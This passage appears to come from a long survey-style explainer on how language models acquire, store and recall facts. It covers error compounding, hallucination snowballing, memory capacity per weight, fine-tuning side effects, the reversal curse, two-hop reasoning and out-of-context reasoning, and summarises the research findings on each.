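With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), this gives about 37%, and at 5,000 tokens it gives 0.7%. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign, and he favors systems that plan an answer before putting it into words.

The formula is correct, but its pessimistic result depends on e staying the same. If e falls tenfold, a model can write ten times as much with the same reliability. For a 99% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error, e must be about 0.00001. That is demanding, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

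A common objection is that most tokens carry no factual claim. In "Shearer was born in Los Angeles", the model could get the place wrong but is unlikely to get "in" wrong. This is true, but it weakens the argument less than people tend to think. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 tokens can introduce a false claim. If each of those has an error chance of 0.001, the text has a 95% chance of containing no false claims. But if 0.001 is the average over all the tokens, the 50 risky ones must each have an error chance of 0.02. The text's chance is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, almost the same as if all 1,000 tokens were equally risky. The objection is a better reason to count claims instead of tokens, since a short list of obscure birth dates may be riskier than a long text that makes few claims.

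LeCun's assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model averages one error per text, but the errors come ten at a time because one error leads to more. Then 90% of texts contain no errors and the rest contain ten each. Under LeCun's assumption, only 37% of texts would contain no errors.

Zhang, Press and colleagues showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) that one error by a language model can lead to more. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models often gave a wrong yes or no immediately, then made false claims to support it. When the researchers showed them those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. So the false claims often came from the answer the models had already given, not from a lack of knowledge.

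LeCun's weakest assumption is that a text can't recover from an error. If a model caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors before answering, the per-token error rate in its answer would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the chance of an error-free 1,000-token text would rise from 37% to 90%. (This assumes the model wouldn't make correct statements wrong.) Models that write out their reasoning first have a chance to do this, since a wrong step does no harm if a later step corrects it.

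In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total over many steps. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes on later ones. Making a model larger didn't remove this effect, but having it reason before each answer largely did. LeCun was therefore right that a model's own errors can lead to more errors and that size alone doesn't fix this, but the fix didn't require abandoning token-by-token prediction.

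Correction works best where the model can recompute the answer, as with a sum. If it has invented Captain Dall's birth year, rereading the sentence gives it no new information, and the mistake will stay unless the model drops the claim or looks it up. LeCun's formula is therefore most accurate for long closed-book texts full of obscure facts. It predicts that the share of such texts without an error will shrink exponentially as the number of claims grows. This holds even for larger models, though the share will shrink more slowly if they make fewer errors per claim. If the error rate per claim rose toward the end of long texts, that would suggest snowballing, which is worse than LeCun assumed.

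## How facts get from training text into the weights

Researchers can now partly answer Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to where a language model keeps its information about a person. They have tracked how facts get stored in a model's weights during training, estimated how many facts the weights can hold, and traced roughly how a model gets from a name to an answer. Much of this work uses invented people and places, so the researchers can be sure that each fact is new to the model and can control how often it appears and in what words.

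### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and continued training them with made-up passages added to the data. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars, under a leader called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical wording, and some ten times in different wording, with 100 training steps between appearances. Throughout, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct phrase in test sentences about each passage.

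Each exposure to the passage quickly raised the probability the model gave to the right answer, which then began to fall again. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that drew on several sentences. The gains added up if the next exposure came soon enough. A model therefore learns a fact gradually rather than at a single moment, and a reader notices only once the right answer has become more probable than the alternatives.

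The forgetting followed a regular pattern. If R is the share of the gain that the model still has t steps after the peak, then

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Forgetting is logarithmic, so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For copied sentences, in a model partway through training, the forgetting rate, a, was 0.25 when the passages were identical and 0.21 when the wording varied. Identical passages produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and the two methods ended at a similar level.

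The line reaches zero if extended far enough. If a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, the gains don't accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues think this explains why models miss facts that few training documents mention. The explanation is plausible, but they estimated how long the gain lasts by extrapolating their curves, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts.

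The results also separate the effects of model size and the amount of training text, which people often lump together as "scale". A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion. But a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. More text seems to help because it repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them, not because earlier training makes a model learn new facts faster. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that models will eventually learn a fact from one document, as people often do.

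### A plateau before the first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process from the start of training. They trained small models, with about 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They tested each person's details in sentences whose wording the model had not seen for that person, so it couldn't pass by reciting its training text.

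The models first learned how common each answer was, such as what share of people came from Shanghai, but not which people it applied to. They then stopped improving for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models started to learn facts about each person only after the plateau.

During the plateau, the models came to pay more attention to people's names, though their scores didn't show it. Attention is the mechanism language models use to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Early in training, when predicting a birthplace, the models paid little attention to the person's name and more to phrases such as "is a native of", so training had no good way to connect a wrong birthplace with the name. To test whether this lack of attention to names caused the plateau, the researchers trained new models from scratch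 but made them use attention patterns from a model that was already past it, and the new models had no plateau.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared far more often than others, but the models then took longer to learn about the people who appeared least often. Training on a small group first and on everybody afterward gave better results than any fixed mixture the researchers tried.

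The most worrying result is that as soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training data, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in it. A real model asked when Captain Dall was born will therefore often put too much confidence in one year instead of spreading it evenly. The models were still less confident about people who were missing from the data than about those in it, and this difference could help determine when a model should abstain.

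### How often a fact has to appear

Studying real facts is harder, because researchers have to find them in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for thousands of trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

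The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand, all counted as relevant, contained enough information to answer the question. People did best on the questions about rare facts when they had the necessary text in front of them, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. To test directly whether relevant documents improve accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and trained it again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had done badly on them too.

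Collecting more web pages may not help models learn rare facts much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them. Larger models did better on rare facts, but improved so slowly that the researchers expected BLOOM to need more than a quintillion weights to match people on them. Their introduction gives a quadrillion as an example, which is a thousand times fewer. Either number would make it impractical to match people on rare facts through scale alone. But extrapolating that far from one family of models was risky, and newer models store rare facts much better than the forecast implies.

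### Memorized text that can't answer a question

A language model may be unable to use a fact even when the fact appears in the training text often enough to be memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. They wrote one six-sentence biography for each person, giving the same six kinds of detail in the same order. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, came from Princeton, New Jersey, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

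They trained a model with GPT-2's design on these biographies alone, going through them hundreds of times, until it could reproduce the details almost perfectly. Next they fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. These were questions and answers about half of the people, such as where Forger was born. Finally they asked the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had memorized those people's biographies just as well, and it had now been trained on questions in this format.

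The model got 9.7% right. Larger models and more passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem. But accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal state at various points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until the model was about to write it. The model had learned something like "the person with this birth date, from this city, who went to this university, works for Meta". A question gives only the name, without the other details the model needs to recall the employer. The model did better on questions about birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography, and answered 33% of them correctly. With five varied biographies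 per person, the classifier could predict almost every detail as soon as the model had read the name.

This probably explains why BART, the older model mentioned earlier, had trouble answering questions about details it had memorized. It also means that the variety of documents matters as well as their number. A birth notice copied word for word onto fifty genealogy sites may help a model less than five independent accounts of the birth.

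The experiment was deliberately harsh, since real text is rarely so uniform. Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to reduce the problem. Giving only some people varied biographies also improved the answers about everyone else, so the many differently worded pages about celebrities may help models learn about obscure people. Mixing the questions into the original training, instead of adding them afterward, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with a single biography per person. Still, the risk is greatest for singleton facts, which appear only once in the training text and so in only one wording.

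### How much fits

Models may make mistakes about people simply because they lack the capacity to store all the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They counted knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A birth city drawn at random from 200 counts as log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. All the details of one invented person, including the pronoun, come to 47.6 bits.

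A model gets credit only for what it has learned. For each person, the number of bits is

log₂(S) − p / ln 2

where S is the number of possible combinations of details, and p is the model's total training penalty on the words that state them. A model that predicts every detail with certainty has no penalty and gets all 47.6 bits. One that guesses at random has a penalty that cancels the whole amount. A model that knew everything about Forger except her birth city would get 40. Adding this up over everyone, with a similar amount for learning the names, and dividing by the number of weights gives the model's capacity per weight.

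Across models with 1 million to 500 million weights, the best consistently stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Reaching 2 bits required each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, models stored about half as much. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Labeling the useful text with its source reduced that loss to a factor of two.

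For a model with 7 billion weights, a common size for one that runs on a single computer, these rates give the following totals.

| Training conditions | Bits per weight | Total for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits |

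Fourteen billion bits is 1.75 gigabytes, enough for the details of about 290 million invented people if their names take up no space. In the table's worst case, the same model would have room for only about 7 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. That comparison depends on a guess about how much knowledge a page of prose contains, and the estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model assumes that the pattern holds for models 14 times larger than any they tested.

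*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two other estimates. Morris and colleagues put capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight, and Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a huge public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Morris's figure is fairly close to the earlier one, given how differently one can define a stored fact. Lu's result suggests that models may have much less room for real facts. But none of these estimates makes it likely that a large model lacks room for something as well documented as Harry Shearer's nationality, so mistakes like that one need another explanation.

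### From a name to an answer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention part and then a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Zucchet and colleagues summarize earlier findings, especially those of Mor Geva and Kevin Meng with their co-authors, on how these parts recall a fact.

Suppose the text so far is "Harry Shearer was born in". In an early layer, attention gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. The feed-forward parts of the next layers then work rather like a lookup table, with the name as the key. They add information that the weights associate with the name, which might include acting, *The Simpsons* and Los Angeles. Attention in a late layer uses "was born in" to select the birthplace and copies it to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word.

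Meng and colleagues located some of these steps in 2022 with a method called causal tracing. They ran a model on a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly completed with "Seattle", and saved its internal state at every token and layer. They then added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved state at one token and layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name had a large effect, and the feed-forward parts there seemed to matter most.

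Causal tracing doesn't quite show that those layers store the fact. Restoring a state shows that the information passes through that point, but it could have come from weights elsewhere. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers picked out by causal tracing were a poor guide to which layers to edit to change a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the feed-forward parts from their models. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the models still stored about 2 bits per weight, so attention can store facts too. With 100 exposures, however, removing those parts cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. The lookup-table account is probably right about where ordinary models mostly keep facts, but they could keep some elsewhere.

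Marcus is therefore partly right. A model does have something like an entry for Harry Shearer, but that entry shares its weights with the entries for many other people, and nobody can simply find one fact in it and correct it.

### Facts added late

This sharing causes trouble when developers try to teach a trained model new facts. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new invented people, and within a few hundred steps the models had lost much of what they knew about the old ones while learning very little about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped, but it didn't prevent the initial loss of knowledge.

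Real models have a similar problem. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it hallucinate more about facts it did know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They sorted simple questions by whether the model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 it always got right and 8,000 it never got right. They set aside other questions it had always answered correctly.

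In the first pass or two through the fine-tuning data, the model mostly learned the question format, and it answered 93% of held-out questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78% as it memorized the unfamiliar answers. When the fine-tuning data contained only facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

There are two main explanations for why fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it less accurate on old ones. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others have argued that fine-tuning on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues think the new facts damage old ones with similar names. To test this, they taught a model which countries various made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had code-like names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both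 sets completely. Its accuracy on the old facts fell by 39 percentage points after a million new places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points after a million with code-like names. If the model had learned to guess, or had run out of room for facts, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

They explain the difference with a simple model of memory. Suppose the weights represent each name as a list of numbers, k, and link it to an answer. Learning a new fact then shifts the scores of the possible answers for an old name by

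shift = learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_old)

The last factor is large when the two names have similar representations, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there. Training on the code-like name barely affects where it places Milan.

The experiment is good evidence about facts a model already knew, but it doesn't rule out Schulman's explanation, and both effects could easily be real. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only when the model used to get it right. Schulman's argument is at least as much about questions a model could never answer, and it has some support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which fine-tuned models, asked about things they didn't know, imitated the answers they had seen for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning.

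The damage to old facts is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalized later versions for drifting away from the copy's predictions. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. A developer who doesn't need to add facts can more simply train only the attention parts. Trained this way, the model learned the question format, kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, and picked up almost none of the new ones. This fits the view that ordinary models store facts mostly in their feed-forward parts. On a more typical set of 15,000 instructions and responses, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with the drift penalty, and 0.9 with attention-only training.

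### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to see how often they lack a fact and how often they have it but fail to produce it. The researchers didn't look inside the models, partly because the leading models' weights are secret and partly because they consider it unsettled whether doing so reliably shows what a model has stored.

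The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it either continue the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually got either one right. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. For example, two asked where Oasis played its first show, and two asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model usually answered each of the four correctly.

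By this measure, the leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall between a quarter and a third of those. The gap between storage and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, but it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Model size mainly affected storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

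Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. On multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for the models than the others, so the models could recognize answers that they couldn't produce.

These results are strong evidence against the old idea that rare facts are absent from the weights, but they probably overstate the gap between what models store and what they know. A model needed only one success out of two to count as having stored a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. The article excerpt, typically about 100 words, could also help a model guess, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Developers also probably train heavily on Wikipedia, so a fact from even an unpopular page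 is much more likely to be stored than one about a soldier recorded only in a parish register.

If a fact is in the weights but hard to recall, reasoning before answering might help. Calderon and colleagues found that it let models designed for reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The benefit is a little surprising, since there is nothing to work out in a question about where a band first played.

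In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps a model recall facts. First, the extra text gives the model more computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the repeated words "Let me think", its accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse. Second, stating related facts helps the model recall the right one. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it the facts from its earlier reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed.

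Models may not yet be very good at using reasoning to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that training with rewards for correct answers can improve it. Developers have mostly used such training for mathematics and code, where good reasoning looks quite different from the kind that helps with recall, such as listing Nepalese kings.

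Recalling related facts also gives a model more chances to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in Gemini's reasoning. On the SimpleQA questions, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. They estimated that keeping only the attempts with true supporting facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

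## Whether models combine facts learned from separate documents

A model can store a fact and still fail to connect it with anything else it has stored. A person who reads that Harry Shearer played Derek Smalls in *This Is Spinal Tap* can also say who played Derek Smalls. If they have read elsewhere that Shearer was born in Los Angeles, they can work out that the actor who played Smalls was born there, even if no document says so. If training makes connections like these, a model can answer many questions that its training text never answers directly. Otherwise, it will be reliable only on conclusions that somebody has already written down.

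### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest connection of this kind by fine-tuning versions of GPT-3 on sentences that each described an invented celebrity. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, the description always came first. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then asked about every fact in both directions. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results.

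| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when it reversed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the questions were reversed and the model was given Barrington's description, it assigned her name no more probability than the name of another invented celebrity. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. Adding other celebrities whose descriptions appeared in both orders didn't help either, even though those examples could have taught the model that such facts can be reversed. But models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference.

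*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse in terms of inverse relations. A model is trained on a fact A R B, where R is a relation such as "is the mother of", and is then asked for A given B and the inverse relation, "is the child of". This is more precise than the usual description, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", because not every sentence of that form can be reversed. "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Paris, and a model that reversed every sentence would make new mistakes.

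Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation based on how training changes the weights. When the text gives Barrington's name and then her film, the penalty depends on how well the model predicts the film from the name, so the update changes the weights to make her name bring up the film. Making the film bring up her name might be useful later, but it would not lower the penalty on this sentence. The explanation fits the lookup-table account of the feed-forward layers, with the name as the key.

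Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked about the same pairs in reverse, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had kept only pairs that GPT-4 got right in the other direction. They also couldn't check how often its training text mentioned the parent first. For both reasons, the test with invented celebrities is better evidence.

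Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Even when given every detail in a biography, the models almost never produced the person's name unless some training biographies had put details before the name. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could supply the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

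Newer models do much better on facts from Wikipedia. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reversing the question made GPT-5 only somewhat worse at recalling the facts it had stored. But a fact from Wikipedia probably appears elsewhere on the web in the opposite order, so this result doesn't show that a model can now learn both directions from one sentence. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem will persist even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most things come up rarely. They propose training on every text twice, once forward and once backward, with names left intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

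Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

These methods seem to work by teaching the model each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several of them and found that reversal succeeded only if training also had the model predict the thing it would later have to name. Inside the models, the forward and reverse versions of a fact looked like separate entries, and there was little sign of a single fact that could be read either way. Separate entries are enough to answer a reversed question, such as who played Derek Smalls, but the finding suggests that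 other kinds of conclusion will need training of their own.

### Comparing and classifying stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a model could perform a very simple operation on a stored fact. They took a model that could give the birth dates of invented people almost perfectly, and fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. A few examples should be enough, since there are only twelve months to sort. After fine-tuning on examples about 10,000 people, the model was right about 76% of the time on new people, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote down the month before answering, it was right 94% of the time.

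In a harder task, the researchers gave each of 100 university majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked the model which of two people had studied the luckier subject. With 50,000 people in the fine-tuning data, the model got 54% right, close to chance, when it answered immediately and 99.6% when it first wrote down both majors. Training it to write them down hardly improved its immediate answers. Some models could even give a full birth date but not the year alone, apparently because American dates put the year last and the models had to produce "October 2" before they could produce "1996".

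GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. When asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. It stated the birth dates correctly 99% of the time and could usually compare them once it had written them out. GPT-4 could also tell whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing down the sum, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

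Nonfiction writers often compare when people lived without giving the dates. A biography might say that a general was older than his rival, or that a composer died before her teacher. A model can get such a comparison wrong even if it would give both dates correctly when asked for each one.

### Chains of two facts

Researchers have most often studied chains of questions, in which the answer to one is the subject of the next. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was called Lula. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the entity that links the two facts, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge.

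Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the bridge inside Llama 2 models while the models processed 45,595 such prompts. For example, they changed the song in a prompt from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the model's internal state moved toward "Stevie". The state moved toward the new bridge in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. They then strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40%, against 25% by chance.

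The results varied a lot by type of question, and for some types both effects appeared more than 80% of the time. Increasing model size from 7 billion to 70 billion weights made models clearly better at identifying the singer but hardly any better at using that identification to find his mother.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, because the model may have used a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* includes a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly just because its training text often mentions her together with the United States.

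Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts to rule out shortcuts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first circulated as *The Two-Hop Curse*. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of separately stated facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts and then had to answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

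All four models learned the separate facts and could usually answer the combined question if they wrote "Hay" first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama did better when both facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

Llama also did better when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favorite language. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew. It scored about 20%. So it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both, which is well above chance but too low to rely on.

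### Why the chain breaks

A language model runs each of its layers once, in a fixed order, before it picks the next token. To complete the "Superstition" prompt without writing anything else first, the model has to retrieve "Stevie Wonder" in one layer and his mother in a later one. If the weights linking Stevie Wonder to his mother are in layer 10, and the name doesn't emerge until layer 20, the model can't use those weights because layer 10 has already run.

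Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found evidence for this account in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They used an existing method, Patchscopes, to turn a model's internal state at each layer into words as it processed prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". John Lennon usually appeared in the early layers and Yoko Ono only later. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (such as Lennon) first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it answered incorrectly.

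The researchers then took the model's internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one, and let the computation continue from there. This produced the right answer in between 32% and 66% of the cases that had failed, depending on the model. This is good evidence that some of the missing facts were stored in layers the computation had already passed. The share of failures this explains is probably lower than those figures, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked.

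Small models trained from scratch show how this arrangement might develop. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on random facts about 2,000 made-up entities and many of the two-hop conclusions that follow from them. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but could work out at most 9.2% of the conclusions left out of the data. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

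Their explanation is that joining facts eventually becomes cheaper than memorizing conclusions. If there are N facts and φ conclusions per fact in the training data, then

entries needed to memorize everything = (1 + φ)N

entries needed to combine facts ≤ 2N

The second figure is as high as 2N because the model needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, where it looks up the second link of a chain. In this experiment φ was 7.2, so memorizing took at least four times as many entries. A penalty on large weights during training gradually favored the solution with fewer entries. At a φ of 18, the model learned to combine facts almost as fast as it learned the facts themselves.

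However, the model made the upper copy of a fact only if that fact had served as the second link in some training example. It never learned to draw two-hop conclusions from facts it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million steps. Obscure subjects would have the same problem. Many sentences on the web draw conclusions from facts about Stevie Wonder's life, but none do so for a soldier who appears only in one parish register, so training would not create the upper copy of his details that two-hop conclusions require.

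After long training, however, the same kind of model could compare two entities even when it had seen the facts about them only separately. It could look up both values at the same time in its lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models may have struggled with comparisons partly because their training was too short.

The order of the layers can't fully explain the failures, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were stored in random layers, the two links would be in the right order about half the time, so models should score around 50% instead of zero. They also trained Llama to store the first link of each chain in lower layers than the second, and it still failed. They suspect a mismatch like the one behind the reversal curse. A model learns "Hay" as an answer from text about Russ's marriage and as a starting point from text about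 Hay's birth, and its internal representation of the answer may not work for looking up the next fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes studies in which a model retrieved the bridge correctly but its higher layers didn't use it.

### A city identified from distances

The best evidence that training can combine separate documents comes from an experiment with no chains of stated facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from other cities. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometers. Each of the five cities had 5,045 examples, all involving places at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added some noise to the distances. No example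 gave the city's real name or its country.

A person could solve this with a globe. The distance d between two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, and longitudes that differ by Δλ, satisfies

cos(d / R) = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometers. All the points 16,900 kilometers from Sydney form a ring around the opposite point on the globe, which is in the Atlantic south of the Azores. The ring has a radius of about 3,100 kilometers and passes through Paris, but also through a lot of ocean. If another document puts the city 8,200 kilometers from Beijing, only two points remain, one at Paris and one in the sea southwest of Iceland. A third distance decides between them.

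GPT-3.5 was trained on these distances in separate examples, with no chance to write out any reasoning. When the researchers then asked it to identify cities such as City 50337, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average across the five cities. When offered a typical food from the city's country alongside foods from neighboring countries, it assigned the correct one 57% probability. Neither prompt included the distances, so the model had to rely on the changes training had made to its weights. Drawing conclusions from facts learned in training that aren't in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and had it answer immediately, so it probably worked out the city during training rather than when answering.

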